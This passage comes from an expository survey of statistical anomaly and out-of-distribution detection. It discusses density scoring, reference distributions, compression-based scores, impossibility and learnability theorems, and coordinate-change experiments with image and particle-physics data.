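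*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) applies the same idea to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. By default, its denominator comes from a cleaned set of 300,000 pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. These pictures are much closer to real anomalies than uniform noise is, but what the detector treats as anomalous now depends on what the set contains.

Generating outliers from a model of the normal data avoids the need to collect them. *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) does this by reweighting the model according to its own log-density, so that low-density points become more common. The density ratio of these outliers to normal data at any point depends only on the normal density there, which is the form that Järve and colleagues require. If the ratio also falls steadily as the normal density rises, density scoring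 is already the best detector for these outliers, and training against them would add no information about which other points to flag.

### Unlabelled data in place of a guess

Scott and Blanchard avoid guessing the out-distribution by using a second sample that may contain anomalies, without labels. If a fraction π of that sample is anomalous, its density divided by the normal density is

(1 − π) + π × r(x).

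This rises with r(x), so a classifier trained to separate the known normal data from the unlabelled sample learns the optimal ranking without needing π or the distribution of the anomalies. With 1% software clicks, the unlabelled sample is 1.36 times as dense as the human clicks at a wait of 0.01 minutes and 0.99 times as dense at 3 minutes. The excess at short waits reveals the software clicks, even though the density of human clicks is close to its highest there when waits are measured in minutes.

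But the sample must already contain enough anomalies. In Scott and Blanchard's guarantee, the bound on the extra missed anomalies is proportional to 1/π, where π is the share of anomalies in the sample. Halving π doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes roughly four times as much data. If the sample contains no anomalies, the classifier is trained to separate two identical distributions, and its classifications can be arbitrarily bad. For this case, Scott and Blanchard suggest adding a few artificial points drawn uniformly, which makes density scoring the fallback.

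### The cost of naming the out-distribution

An operator without such a sample has to specify how anomalies are distributed, and a wrong choice can cause the detector to miss many of them. Suppose the normal data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the operator expects anomalies from a Gaussian of the same shape centred at (3, 0). The density ratio is e^(3x₁ − 4.5), so the optimal rule with a 5% false-alarm rate flags points with x₁ > 1.645. It catches 91% of these anomalies. Density scoring with the same false-alarm rate flags points more than 2.45 from the centre in any direction and catches 77%.

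If the anomalies are centred at (−3, 0) instead, density scoring still catches 77% of them, while the rule designed for (3, 0) catches about two in a million. An operator who doesn't know which side the anomalies will be on would do better with density scoring here. But that choice also assumes that a distance of 3 means the same thing in every direction.

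## Candidates for a natural reference distribution

Density scoring divides by a constant, and its results depend on the coordinates in which the denominator is constant. An operator who knows nothing about the anomalies might still have a reason to prefer one denominator. Researchers have proposed basing it on the precision of the measuring instrument, a density that represents having no information, the length of an input's shortest description, or a wider collection of data.

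### The precision of the instrument

We record waiting times to finite precision. A stopwatch that displays hundredths of a minute sorts waits into cells 0.01 minutes long, and each cell has an ordinary probability. Evans and Jang (2010), in *Invariant P-values for model checking*, use this to define a measure of surprise that stays the same when the coordinates change.

They ask whether an observation x₀ is a plausible draw from a fully specified distribution when there is no rival distribution to compare it with. For discrete data, they compute a P-value, the probability of drawing an outcome no more probable than x₀. A small P-value means that x₀ is surprising. The obvious continuous version is the probability of drawing a point whose density is no higher than that of x₀. Flagging P-values of 5% or less is then density scoring with a 5% false-alarm rate, so it depends on the choice of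 coordinates in the same way.

Evans and Jang remove that dependence in three steps.

1. They treat the continuous distribution as an approximation to the distribution of rounded readings, for which the discrete P-value is well defined.
2. They assume that all the cells have the same volume. A cell's probability is then roughly proportional to the density inside it, and they prove that the discrete P-value approaches the continuous one as the cells shrink, unless the density oscillates too wildly.
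3. If someone later transforms the readings, the cells no longer have equal volumes. Evans and Jang correct the new density for this distortion, which restores the original P-value.

The unit of measurement and the overall cell size make no difference, but it does matter if the precision varies along the scale, as in the exponential waiting times example.

| How the device records waits | P-value at 0.01 minutes | P-value at 3 minutes |
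|---|---|---|
| In equal steps of time | 0.990 | 0.050 |
| In equal percentage steps | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| As percentiles, by comparing waits | 1 | 1 |

The correction also applies to quantities that combine several readings. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian readings and t = x₁² + x₂². If a device measures t directly in equal steps, the relevant density is the ordinary density of t, which is proportional to e^(−t/2). If someone instead computes t from x₁ and x₂, each measured in equal steps, the corrected density is their joint density integrated along the circle of radius √t, which is proportional to √t × e^(−t/2).

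For t = 0.01, the P-value is 0.995 if a device measured the sum and 0.044 if someone computed it from the readings. With a 5% threshold, the same value is ordinary in the first case and surprising in the second. (Evans and Jang say that both versions treat very small sums as surprising when there is more than one reading, but the measured version does so only when there are three or more.) The pair of readings lies close to the densest point of the plane and has a P-value of 0.995. The correction therefore makes the result independent of how one rescales t, but the result still depends on the decision to look at t instead of the pair.

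The size of the effect depends on the statistic. Evans and Jang examine two standard tests of whether a sample is Gaussian. The correction makes a small difference to the Shapiro–Wilk test, which disappears as the sample grows. But the correction matters even in very large samples for the Jarque–Bera test, which combines measures of a sample's asymmetry and tail weight.

The reference distribution still depends on the choice of instrument. One sound recorder may store air pressure in equal steps, and another may store decibels, which are logarithmic. A step of one decibel covers about 0.00024 pascals at 40 decibels and 0.24 pascals at 100, so loud sounds take up very different amounts of volume in the two recorders' data spaces. Cameras differ in the same way if one stores light intensity and the other stores the usual compressed brightness values. Evans and Jang acknowledge that accuracy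 may vary across the range and that this could change the result, but they do not pursue it.

Viewed as a density ratio, their method assumes that an anomaly is equally likely to produce any reading the instrument can display. This is reasonable for a fault that scrambles the stored digits, but there is no particular reason to expect it of fraud or of software that clicks on a website.

### A stated reference density

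Bayesian statisticians face a similar problem with unknown parameters. A precise hypothesis, such as "the average wait is exactly 1 minute", has probability zero for the same reason as a single point in the slot. The Full Bayesian Significance Test, which Stern and colleagues review, measures the evidence for such a hypothesis.

1. Divide the posterior density (the parameter's density given the data) by the reference density, as described earlier. The quotient is the surprise function.
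2. Find the highest value that the surprise function reaches among the parameter values the hypothesis allows.
3. Add up the posterior probability of all parameter values where the surprise function is no higher than that. The total is the e-value, and a low e-value counts against the hypothesis.

For a hypothesis that a parameter has a single specified value, the e-value is the same calculation as Evans and Jang's P-value, with the reference density in place of the equal cells. Suppose the posterior density of a parameter θ is e^(−θ). The hypothesis θ = 3 has an e-value of 0.050 if the reference density is constant in θ, and 0.21 if the reference density is proportional to 1/θ.

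This procedure has the advantage of making the reference explicit, so critics can challenge it. Statisticians also have some basis for choosing the reference. Each parameter value determines a distribution of observable data, and how easily data would distinguish neighbouring values defines a geometry on the parameter space. Stern and colleagues note that the reference density can be seen as implicitly representing this geometry.

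Photographs and waiting times have no such geometry by default, because a data point does not usually represent a distribution over something else. The closest equivalent is how well an instrument can distinguish neighbouring true values, but that is again the instrument's precision.

### Compressed size

A third candidate depends on how briefly one can describe an input. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, by Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, scores an image by

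S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where p is the trained model's density and L(x) is the size of the image after lossless compression. Both terms are in bits per coordinate, and a higher score means a more anomalous image.

The score S(x) is the logarithm of a ratio, the compressor's probability for image x over the model's. The compressor's probability is 2^(−length), where length is the size of the compressed file in bits. These values can serve as probabilities because they add up to at most 1 over all images, provided the compressor is lossless and no file is the beginning of another. Serrà and colleagues regard the compressor as a universal model with no bias towards any particular kind of content.

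Suppose a plain image takes 2.4 bits per coordinate under the model and 2.0 under the compressor, while a detailed photograph takes 3.5 and 4.2. Density scoring would rate the photograph as more anomalous, but subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives the plain image the higher score, 0.4 against −0.7. Zero is a natural threshold, since a positive score means that the general-purpose compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the specialised model does.

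Serrà and colleagues introduced the correction because simpler images seemed to receive higher density. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and Glow's density rose steadily as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-density was −0.90 or stronger.

With Glow and the compressor FLIF, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 and for traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.931. It helped less with photographs similar to the training data. For CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in different categories, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Part of Glow's CIFAR-100 result may reflect overfitting. Serrà and colleagues compared outliers with the training images, and by that measure unseen CIFAR-10 photographs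 also looked somewhat anomalous, with an AUROC of 0.618.

The result can depend heavily on the compressor. With Glow trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing. FLIF almost always produced the smallest files, but JPEG2000 was better at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.974. An operator without examples of anomalies could not have known which compressor to use.

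The size of a compressed file also depends on the coordinates. If we shuffle the pixel positions of every image in the same way, no information is lost and every density stays the same. But PNG relies on similarities between neighbouring pixels, so it would produce much larger files. The score is stable only if the compressor always receives the pixels in their original order.

### The shortest program

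An ideal compressor would undo the shuffling. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a sequence x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A program of fixed length can restore the order of the pixels, so shuffling changes K by at most a fixed amount, however many images there are.

Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, connected this idea with statistical tests, starting with tests of whether a sequence could have come from a fair coin. For each m, a test lists the sequences it rejects at significance level 2^(−m), and these may make up at most a fraction 2^(−m) of the sequences of each length. A program must be able to generate the lists.

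Martin-Löf showed that a program can also enumerate all such tests, so they can be combined into a universal one. At level m, the universal test rejects everything that the first test rejects at level m + 1, the second at level m + 2, and so on. The rejected fraction is at most 2^(−(m+1)) + 2^(−(m+2)) + … = 2^(−m), as required. If the kth test rejects a sequence at a level above k, the universal test also rejects it, at a level lower by k.

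He then proved that the highest m at which the universal test rejects a sequence of n tosses equals, up to a constant, n minus the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence when given n. The typicality test could flag nothing for a fair coin, but the universal test can flag a hundred heads, a perfect alternation, or 50 heads followed by 50 tails, because all three have short programs. Nobody has to decide in advance whether to count heads or changes. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, so almost all irregular sequences pass.

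Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, expresses the same idea as a ratio. He defines a universal distribution u, which is a weighted mixture of every distribution that a program can approximate from below. For each such distribution q there is a constant c such that q(x) never exceeds c × u(x). The randomness deficiency of x with respect to a normal distribution P is

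log₂(u(x) / P(x)) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x),

where the equality holds up to a constant. This is the compression score with the ideal compressor, and u takes the place of the out-distribution.

The universal distribution u has a better claim to be a natural reference than the other candidates. The average of u(x)/P(x) over normal data is at most 1, so the probability that a normal input has a deficiency, log₂(u(x)/P(x)), of m or more is at most 2^(−m). The operator also does not need to know how anomalies are distributed. If they follow some computable distribution q, the deficiency is at most about as many bits below the logarithm of the optimal ratio, q(x)/P(x), as it takes to describe q.

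For example, each software click gives an average of 5.2 bits of evidence against a human user. If it takes 20 bits to describe "exponential with a mean of 0.01 minutes", about four clicks in a row give enough evidence to offset those bits.

### Invariance up to a constant

In *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, Gács extends the theory to continuous data and proves a conservation law. If a computable map transforms both the data and the distribution, the deficiency of a point can increase by at most a constant that depends on the map. If the inverse map is also computable, the deficiency can change by at most a constant in either direction, which is an approximate version of the invariance principle.

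The all-or-none result for exact invariance has a parallel here. Levin remarks that any function of whole numbers that is exactly invariant under all computable maps must be constant, since for any two numbers some computable map exchanges them. Approximate invariance avoids this because the function's value can change by an amount that depends on the map. A program that exchanges 100 heads with a particular irregular sequence has to contain that sequence, which takes about 100 bits. The allowed change is then about as large as the difference in deficiency between the two sequences, so the exchange can reverse their ranking.

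The ideal has three practical defects. The first is that nobody can compute it. A search can run all short programs side by side and keep the shortest one that has printed x so far, but there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually print x. Given enough time, a monitor using this search could confirm that an input's deficiency is large, but it could never rule that out.

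Second, the constant depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two, but for any given sequence, someone could design a language in which it has a one-bit program. Martin-Löf showed that the choice of universal test doesn't matter for infinite sequences, because all that counts is whether the deficiency is finite or infinite. But real inputs are finite and often short. A single wait recorded to the nearest hundredth of a minute has a probability of about 0.0099 at 0.01 minutes and 0.0005 at 3 minutes, or about 7 and 11 bits. A change of language could easily shift K by more than this 4-bit difference, so the ideal does not determine which wait is more anomalous.

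The third defect concerns P, the distribution of normal data. According to Gács, the formula −log₂ P(x) − K(x) gives the deficiency only up to an error proportional to the length of the shortest description of P. That error is small for a fair coin, but it could be large for a perfect density model of photographs, which might need a very long description. For distributions that no program can compute, he shows that the formula can fail badly. A pair of sequences can score as perfectly random even though one of the two scores as highly non-random.

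### A wider collection of data

Another option is to train a second model on a broad collection that includes the normal data. Le Lan and Dinh list such a "superset" among the possible reference distributions. As with Scott and Blanchard's unlabelled sample, dividing the collection's density by the normal density ranks inputs in the same order as p_other/p_in, where p_other is the density of its other data. The rest of the collection is therefore the assumed out-distribution.

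If the other waiting-time records come from software that waits 0.01 minutes on average, the ratio p_other/p_in is 37.2 at 0.01 minutes and practically zero at 3 minutes. If they come from people who leave the page open and wait 10 minutes on average, the ratio is 0.10 at 0.01 minutes and 1.49 at 3 minutes.

For images, the exact proportions in the collection probably matter less than what it contains. If house numbers make up 1% of the collection, a perfect model of the whole collection needs only about 6.6 more bits to describe a house number than a perfect model of house numbers alone. By comparison, a specialised model that saves even a tenth of a bit per coordinate over the CIFAR-10 model would save 307 bits per image. So a small share of each kind of image may be enough. A broad collection resembles a practical version of Levin's universal mixture, except that it includes only what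 people happened to gather rather than every computable source.

That choice can also make normal data look anomalous. If the normal data are ordinary cat photographs and the wider collection comes from cat shows, where rare breeds are common, a photograph of a rare breed such as the LaPerm will get a high ratio. The detector would then flag a normal cat because of where the wider collection came from.

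Le Lan and Dinh also mention research on exploration in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. This research scores an observation by roughly how much a model would learn from it. The scores do not depend on the coordinates, but they measure what the model has not yet learned. A perfect density model has nothing left to learn, so it would give every observation the same score.

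## What can be proved when the anomalies are not specified

Le Lan and Dinh grant that anomaly detection can be "an ill-posed problem" without prior knowledge. Mathematicians usually call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, has several, or has one that changes abruptly when the data change slightly. Detection from normal data alone has several solutions. The operator knows the in-distribution P, chooses a false-alarm rate, and looks for the detector that catches the most anomalies. But the detection rate also depends on the out-distribution Q, which the operator doesn't know. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, anomalies on the right and anomalies on the left required different rules, although the normal data were the same.

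This leaves room for a compromise that does fairly well against every Q. Several theorems rule out even that.

### Anomalies that a given detector never catches

For any detector that flags a region R containing 5% of the normal data, there is a distribution Q that differs from P, yet the detector never flags a draw from Q. Q is the normal data with R removed, so its density is p/0.95 outside R and 0 inside. For density scoring of the waiting times in minutes, Q consists of ordinary waits shorter than 2.996 minutes.

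This Q is so close to P that even a detector designed for it would have an AUROC of only 0.525. But the detector that flags R also misses any other distribution that stays outside R. If a faulty program always waits between 0.99 and 1.01 minutes, that detector catches none of its clicks, whereas one that flagged only that interval would catch them all with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

Randomizing the detector does not help much. A detector that ignores its input and flags 5% of cases at random catches 5% of any anomalies. Any other detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags some inputs with probability above 5% and others with probability below 5%. If all the anomalies are among the latter, it catches fewer than 5% of them. So 5% is the highest detection rate that a detector can guarantee against every Q, and only a detector that ignores its input can guarantee it. The invariance principle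 led to the same useless detector, but this argument doesn't use that principle and also applies to discrete data.

### The theorem of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath

Sometimes an operator can fix a detector by using its score differently. For example, flagging low densities does worse than chance when the anomalies cluster at the centre of a Gaussian, but flagging high densities would catch many of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that for almost any score there are also anomalies that no such change would help detect.

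Their theorem applies to any score φ that assigns a number to a single input. The score may use the exact density of P, so the result holds even without estimation error. The only condition is that, with positive probability, a normal input shares its score with other possible inputs. The proof then constructs a distribution Q, different from P, such that every rule based on φ flags draws from Q exactly as often as draws from P.

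1. Split the drawing of a normal input into two steps: draw a score from its distribution under P, then draw an input from those with that score.
2. For each score that several inputs share, choose a set A of these inputs that has a conditional probability a strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the density inside A by some λ between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The conditional probability of A falls from a to λa / (1 − (1 − λ)a), which is smaller than a. So Q is not P.
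4. Leave the distribution of the scores alone. Any rule that looks only at the score then flags the same share of inputs under P and Q, and its AUROC is 0.5.

In one example with density as the score, normal data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. Anomalies are drawn from the same Gaussian, but the sign of the second coordinate is flipped whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The resulting points lie only where the signs agree, but each keeps its distance from the centre and hence its density under the Gaussian. Neither density scoring nor the typicality test can therefore distinguish them from normal data. Zhang and colleagues also move each point around its circle about the centre to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. Density scoring again fails, although a detector that flagged the line would catch every anomaly and flag practically no normal data.

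Waiting times in minutes do not meet the theorem's condition, because each wait x has a different density, e^(−x). On the logarithmic scale, many pairs of waits have the same density, such as 0.042 and 4.77 minutes, so no rule based on that density can detect anomalies that replace each long wait with its short partner. Where the theorem does not apply, the simpler argument still does, because any flagged region leaves an unflagged one.

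Both arguments also assume that the detector judges one input at a time, but a batch can reveal more. An operator would notice if waits never exceeded 2.996 minutes, because 90 normal waits in a row have only a 1% chance of all falling below that limit.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every score, including a density ratio, trades detection of some out-distributions for detection of others, so comparing detectors means little until someone fixes the family of out-distributions. A density ratio is the best score when its denominator is the correct out-distribution Q, but that result covers only that Q.

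### Fisher against Neyman and Pearson

Zhang and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is that the input came from P and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution. Statisticians argued for decades over whether such a test needs a more specific alternative.

Ronald Fisher, who made significance tests standard in science, thought a hypothesis could be tested without specifying an alternative. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), he describes a woman who claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She receives eight cups, four of each kind, and has to pick out the four with milk first. Someone guessing gets all eight right with probability 1/70, so a perfect score counts against the hypothesis that she is guessing, even without a theory of how she tells the cups apart.

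In their 1933 paper, the source of the lemma on density ratios, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson begin with an older question about whether stars that appear close together form a real group. They point out that for a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, every exact value has probability zero, so the improbability of the observed value cannot count against a hypothesis. A test should instead control the rates of two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. The second rate has no definite value unless an alternative hypothesis is specified.

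The tea example supports them more than it seems to. Getting all eight cups wrong has the same 1/70 probability under guessing as getting them all right. A test that rejected guessing only when every cup was wrong would have the same false-alarm rate as Fisher's, but it would never detect the ability the woman claimed to have. Fisher counted correct answers because he knew what she claimed.

Fisher's view still fits part of anomaly detection. An operator can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate without specifying the anomalies, and a flag then means that either P produced an unusual input or the input came from another distribution. But the operator installs the detector to catch anomalies, and that makes the Neyman–Pearson demand for a specified alternative hard to avoid.

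### When a learner can succeed

An alternative can be a set of distributions. An operator might rule out only some possibilities, then ask whether a detector trained on finite normal data can handle all the rest. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied this question, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to the AUROC.

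In the simplest version, the learner sees n normal inputs and no anomalies, and chooses a detector from a fixed class. If anomalies make up a share α of later inputs, the detector's error is

(1 − α) × (false-alarm rate) + α × (miss rate).

Detection is learnable for a set of pairs (P, Q) if some learner gets within ε(n) of the lowest error achievable in its class, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every pair in the set and every α, because the learner is given neither Q nor α.

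Fang and colleagues show that this requires one detector to come close to both the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate. If the class contains a detector that flags nothing and another that flags everything, both minimums are zero, and no detector achieves both when P and Q overlap. In the click example, people wait 1 minute on average and software waits 0.01 minutes. If half of all clicks come from software, the detector with the lowest error flags waits below 0.047 minutes. If only 1% do, it flags waits below 0.0001 minutes. A learner trained only on human clicks cannot choose between these two detectors.

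Detection is therefore not learnable over all pairs (P, Q) for any class with at least two different detectors. Ruling out overlap between P and Q does not always make it learnable. In ordinary classification, a class of detectors is learnable if its VC dimension is finite, meaning there is a limit to how many points the class can label in every possible way. Fang and colleagues prove that, for such a class, detection over all non-overlapping pairs is unlearnable if each input is flagged by at least one detector and at least one detector passes infinitely many inputs. Standard fully connected neural networks meet these conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

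Learning becomes possible again under further restrictions:

- If the number of possible inputs is finite and P and Q do not overlap, a learner can flag everything that it has not yet seen. Digital images qualify, but there are 2^24,576 possible images in the CIFAR-10 format, and no dataset could cover enough of them.
- If there are only finitely many candidates for P, detection is learnable exactly when, for each candidate, a single detector comes close to the lowest false-alarm and miss rates for every Q that may accompany it.
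- If normal data and anomalies together have a density between 1/b and b with respect to a finite reference measure, detection is learnable when the class has limited capacity and contains an error-free detector for every pair.
- If a minimum distance separates anomalies from normal data in a closed and bounded space, flagging inputs far from their nearest normal examples works.

The third restriction, the upper limit on density, again depends on the reference measure. It prevents anomalies from concentrating in a region with almost no volume, but a density that is bounded in one coordinate system may be unbounded in another.

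### What the 2025 results add

Fang and colleagues require one rate of learning for all pairs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability. They also consider a weaker, non-uniform kind, in which the learner may collect as many examples as the particular P requires before stopping. They prove that ruling out overlap is still not enough, even with no restriction on the class of detectors. This refutes Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension and the existence of an error-free detector for every pair would suffice.

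Suppose the normal inputs look like random numbers between 0 and 1. They may be uniform over the whole interval, with all anomalies outside it, in which case a detector should accept every number in the interval. Or they may come from a billion fixed points in the interval, with anomalies at other points in between, in which case a detector should accept only those billion points. A thousand examples will almost certainly contain no repeats in either case, so the learner has to treat both alike. Collecting more examples doesn't remove the problem, because it would recur with a larger number of fixed points.

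Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) over all non-overlapping pairs. With 1% anomalies this is 0.0099, whereas a detector that flags nothing has an error of 0.01. Stronger assumptions give better results:

| Assumption about normal data and anomalies | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
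| A known minimum distance between them | Possible | Possible if the range of normal data has a known limit |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a density that changes at a limited rate | Possible | Possible if the range of normal data has a known limit |
| No overlap, and normal data fill a convex region (two or more dimensions) | Impossible | Impossible |
| The same, and normal data have a density | Possible | Impossible |

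"Impossible" here means that no learner handles every pair that meets the assumption. The successful learners all pass an input only if, given the examples, no permitted out-distribution could produce it. With a minimum distance τ, the learner passes everything within τ of an example. For the ball in the 10-centimetre slot and a distance of 1 centimetre, the probability that 100 drops leave part of the slot uncovered is below 0.03%.

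When the normal region is convex, the learner accepts only points inside the smallest convex shape that contains the examples. Garov and Chaudhuri give a case where this fails. If nearly all normal data lie exactly on a circle and the rest inside it, the smallest convex shape around any finite number of examples is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the learner flags nearly every new normal point. This cannot happen if the distribution has a density, because a circle has zero area and would therefore have zero probability.

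The absence of overlap is the only assumption in the table that still holds after every continuous invertible change of coordinates. Such a change can make a convex region non-convex or shrink a distance towards zero. The absence of overlap is therefore the only assumption that satisfies the invariance principle, but unlike the others, it is not sufficient for learning.

### Do photographs and house numbers overlap?

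The two explanations for why models trained on CIFAR-10 give house numbers a higher density than photographs also differ on whether the two distributions overlap.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the distributions of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs do not overlap. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. A perfect density model would then give every house number a density of zero and every photograph a positive density, so density scoring would make no errors. A change of coordinates would not alter this, because the zeros would remain. Under this assumption, the reversal must come from errors in estimating the density. They admit that nobody can test the assumption.

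Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere. Under this assumption, even a perfect model can rank anomalies above normal data, so the criterion itself may be at fault. They argue that we generally don't know whether anomalies lie outside the range of normal data, and appeal to the effect of slight Gaussian noise.

The noise makes Le Lan and Dinh's premise true, but it does not make their explanation of the reversal any more likely. Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1, that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and that every photograph differs from a given house number by a root mean square of at least 0.1 per colour value. The exact density of the noisy photographs is then positive at the house number, but it is lower than at a typical noisy photograph by a factor of more than e^100,000. Density scoring on the pixel values would still flag the house number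 as an anomaly. Other coordinates could reverse the order, but only by distorting the space enormously.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that if the two sets of images overlapped, no detector could separate them without error, and a wrong model could do better than the right one. They demonstrate the second point by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution. A smaller model, trained briefly on 40,000 of its samples, fitted that distribution noticeably worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but was better at telling the samples from photographs of celebrities, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the exact density. Zhang and colleagues count such consequences against the idea that the image datasets overlap. But the result is also an example of Le Lan and Dinh's claim, since the exact density was not the best score.

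### How a small error can reverse the ranking

Zhang and colleagues show that a very small estimation error is enough to cause the failure, so misestimation could be the cause even though models trained on CIFAR-10 almost never generate house numbers. Suppose the normal data are uniform over a million items and the anomalies are uniform over 10,000 others. A perfect model gives each normal item a probability of 10^(−6) and each anomaly zero.

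Moving 1% of the probability from the normal items to the anomalies, spread evenly, gives each anomaly 0.01/10,000 = 10^(−6) and leaves each normal item with 0.99 × 10^(−6). Every anomaly is now more probable than every normal item, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The average log-probability of normal data barely changes, from −13.8155 to −13.8256. If there are only 100 anomalies, moving 0.01% of the probability also reduces the AUROC to 0. The average is then −13.8156, and only one in 10,000 generated items is an anomaly.

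The example works only if the anomalies occupy far less volume than the normal data. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible for images, because many more combinations of pixels produce a textured picture than a smooth one.

They also trained PixelCNN++ on pictures of clothing in two ways. Ordinary training gave an average log-density of −1,550 for unseen clothing and an AUROC of 0.097 for detecting handwritten digits. Training that also lowered the density of digits gave a log-density of −1,562 and an AUROC of 1.000. The two models thus fit normal data almost equally well, but the first failed almost completely at detecting digits and the second succeeded completely, because its training used examples of the anomalies.

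Misestimation could therefore fully explain the image failures, though this has not been proved. But an operator who assumes no overlap is still making an assumption about anomalies, and that assumption solves the problem only if P is known exactly. Garov and Chaudhuri's theorem shows that it is not enough for a learner with finite data.

### The worst case and the anomalies that occur

All these impossibility results show that some out-distribution defeats a detector or learner, but not that such distributions are common. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the theory lets an adversary choose the distributions, whereas no adversary chooses them in benchmark tests. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties, and that a theory of average performance might give more positive results.

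Averaging over possible out-distributions requires weights, however, and choosing the weights is another way to specify the anomalies. A detector's average detection rate equals its detection rate against the mixture of out-distributions with those weights, so the best detector on average ranks inputs by the density ratio between P and that mixture. This is density scoring if the mixture is uniform, but if the mixture equals P, no detector does better than chance.

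If an operator in the Gaussian example thinks the anomalies are equally likely to be centred at (3, 0) or (−3, 0), they should flag points with x₁ above 1.96 or below −1.96. This rule catches 85% of the anomalies whichever centre is correct, compared with 77% for density scoring. The operator can therefore improve detection by narrowing the anomalies to two possible centres, without knowing which is correct.

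Such weights help little when someone can choose the anomalies after seeing the detector. A thief who learns which card payments a bank flags can make only other kinds of payments, and the bank then faces the worst case.

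## Experiments that change the representation

Le Lan and Dinh's propositions show that some change of coordinates makes density scoring fail, but not how much the representations used in practice affect detection. Several experiments provide evidence about this effect, but only the one from particle physics changes nothing except the coordinates. In most of the others, a neural network replaces each image with a shorter list of numbers, which also discards information.

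### Two Gaussians in three coordinate systems

Kasieczka and colleagues wanted to warn physicists who search for unknown particles by flagging improbable collisions. Their simplest test uses artificial data with two coordinates. In the background (the normal data), each coordinate follows a standard Gaussian. In the signal (the anomalies), each follows a Gaussian with mean 1 and the same spread. They trained three detectors on these data:

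- An autoencoder, a network that compresses each point to a single number and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns from background only, and its anomaly score is the reconstruction error.
- A normalizing flow, trained on background only and used for density scoring.
- A weakly supervised classifier, which learns to separate a pure background sample from a mixed sample. Signal makes up 10% of the whole dataset.

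They then repeated the training after each of two changes of coordinates. One replaces each value x with its percentile Φ(x), and the other replaces it with tanh(x + 2), which squeezes the number line into the interval from −1 to 1.

The results appear only as curves, but for a single coordinate and exact densities we can calculate the AUROC that each method would have.

| Coordinate | Density scoring | Density ratio |
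|---|---|---|
| x | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Φ(x) | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| tanh(x + 2) | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Density scoring does worse than chance in the third row because tanh(x + 2) flattens out as x grows. Its slope is 0.071 at x = 0, the centre of the background, and 0.0099 at x = 1, the centre of the signal. Dividing the original background density by these slopes gives 5.6 and 24.5, so the background is now over four times as dense at the centre of the signal as at its own centre.

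The trained networks followed the same pattern. The autoencoder and the flow did reasonably well in the original coordinates, failed on percentiles, and systematically kept background in preference to signal after the tanh map. The classifier performed equally well in all three representations.

The classifier learns a density ratio, in which the effect of changing coordinates cancels, so the change could not have affected an ideal classifier. After the tanh map, half of all signal values lie between 0.995 and 1, and a real network still had to distinguish them from the background values squeezed into the same interval. It succeeded, but on a small problem with two coordinates. It also had an advantage over the other two detectors because its training data contained the anomalies.

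This experiment directly confirms the theory, including for an autoencoder, which does not calculate a density. But it provides little evidence of how often the problem arises, because Kasieczka and colleagues chose the maps to produce extreme effects.

### Jet masses and their logarithms

Their second test uses a more realistic choice of coordinates. The LHC Olympics dataset contains simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. In most of them, well-understood processes produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. In the signal events, a hypothetical heavy particle decays into two lighter ones with masses of 500 and 100 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), and each of these produces a jet. The masses of the two jets therefore help distinguish signal events from the others. Physicists often take the logarithms of these masses before training a network,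 because the masses cover a wide range.

Taking the logarithms of an event's two jet masses multiplies its density by the product of those masses. The product is 50,000 for the signal's masses of 500 and 100 GeV, and 2,500 for two jets of 50 GeV. The density of an event with the signal's masses therefore increases 20-fold relative to that of an event with two light jets.

Kasieczka and colleagues trained a flow on background events in each coordinate system and selected the 1% of events with the lowest density. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events. Two random 1% selections would share about 1%, so the overlap was well above chance, but most of each selection depended on whether the flow received masses or logarithms. Some of the disagreement may come from estimation error, since each flow learned its density separately.

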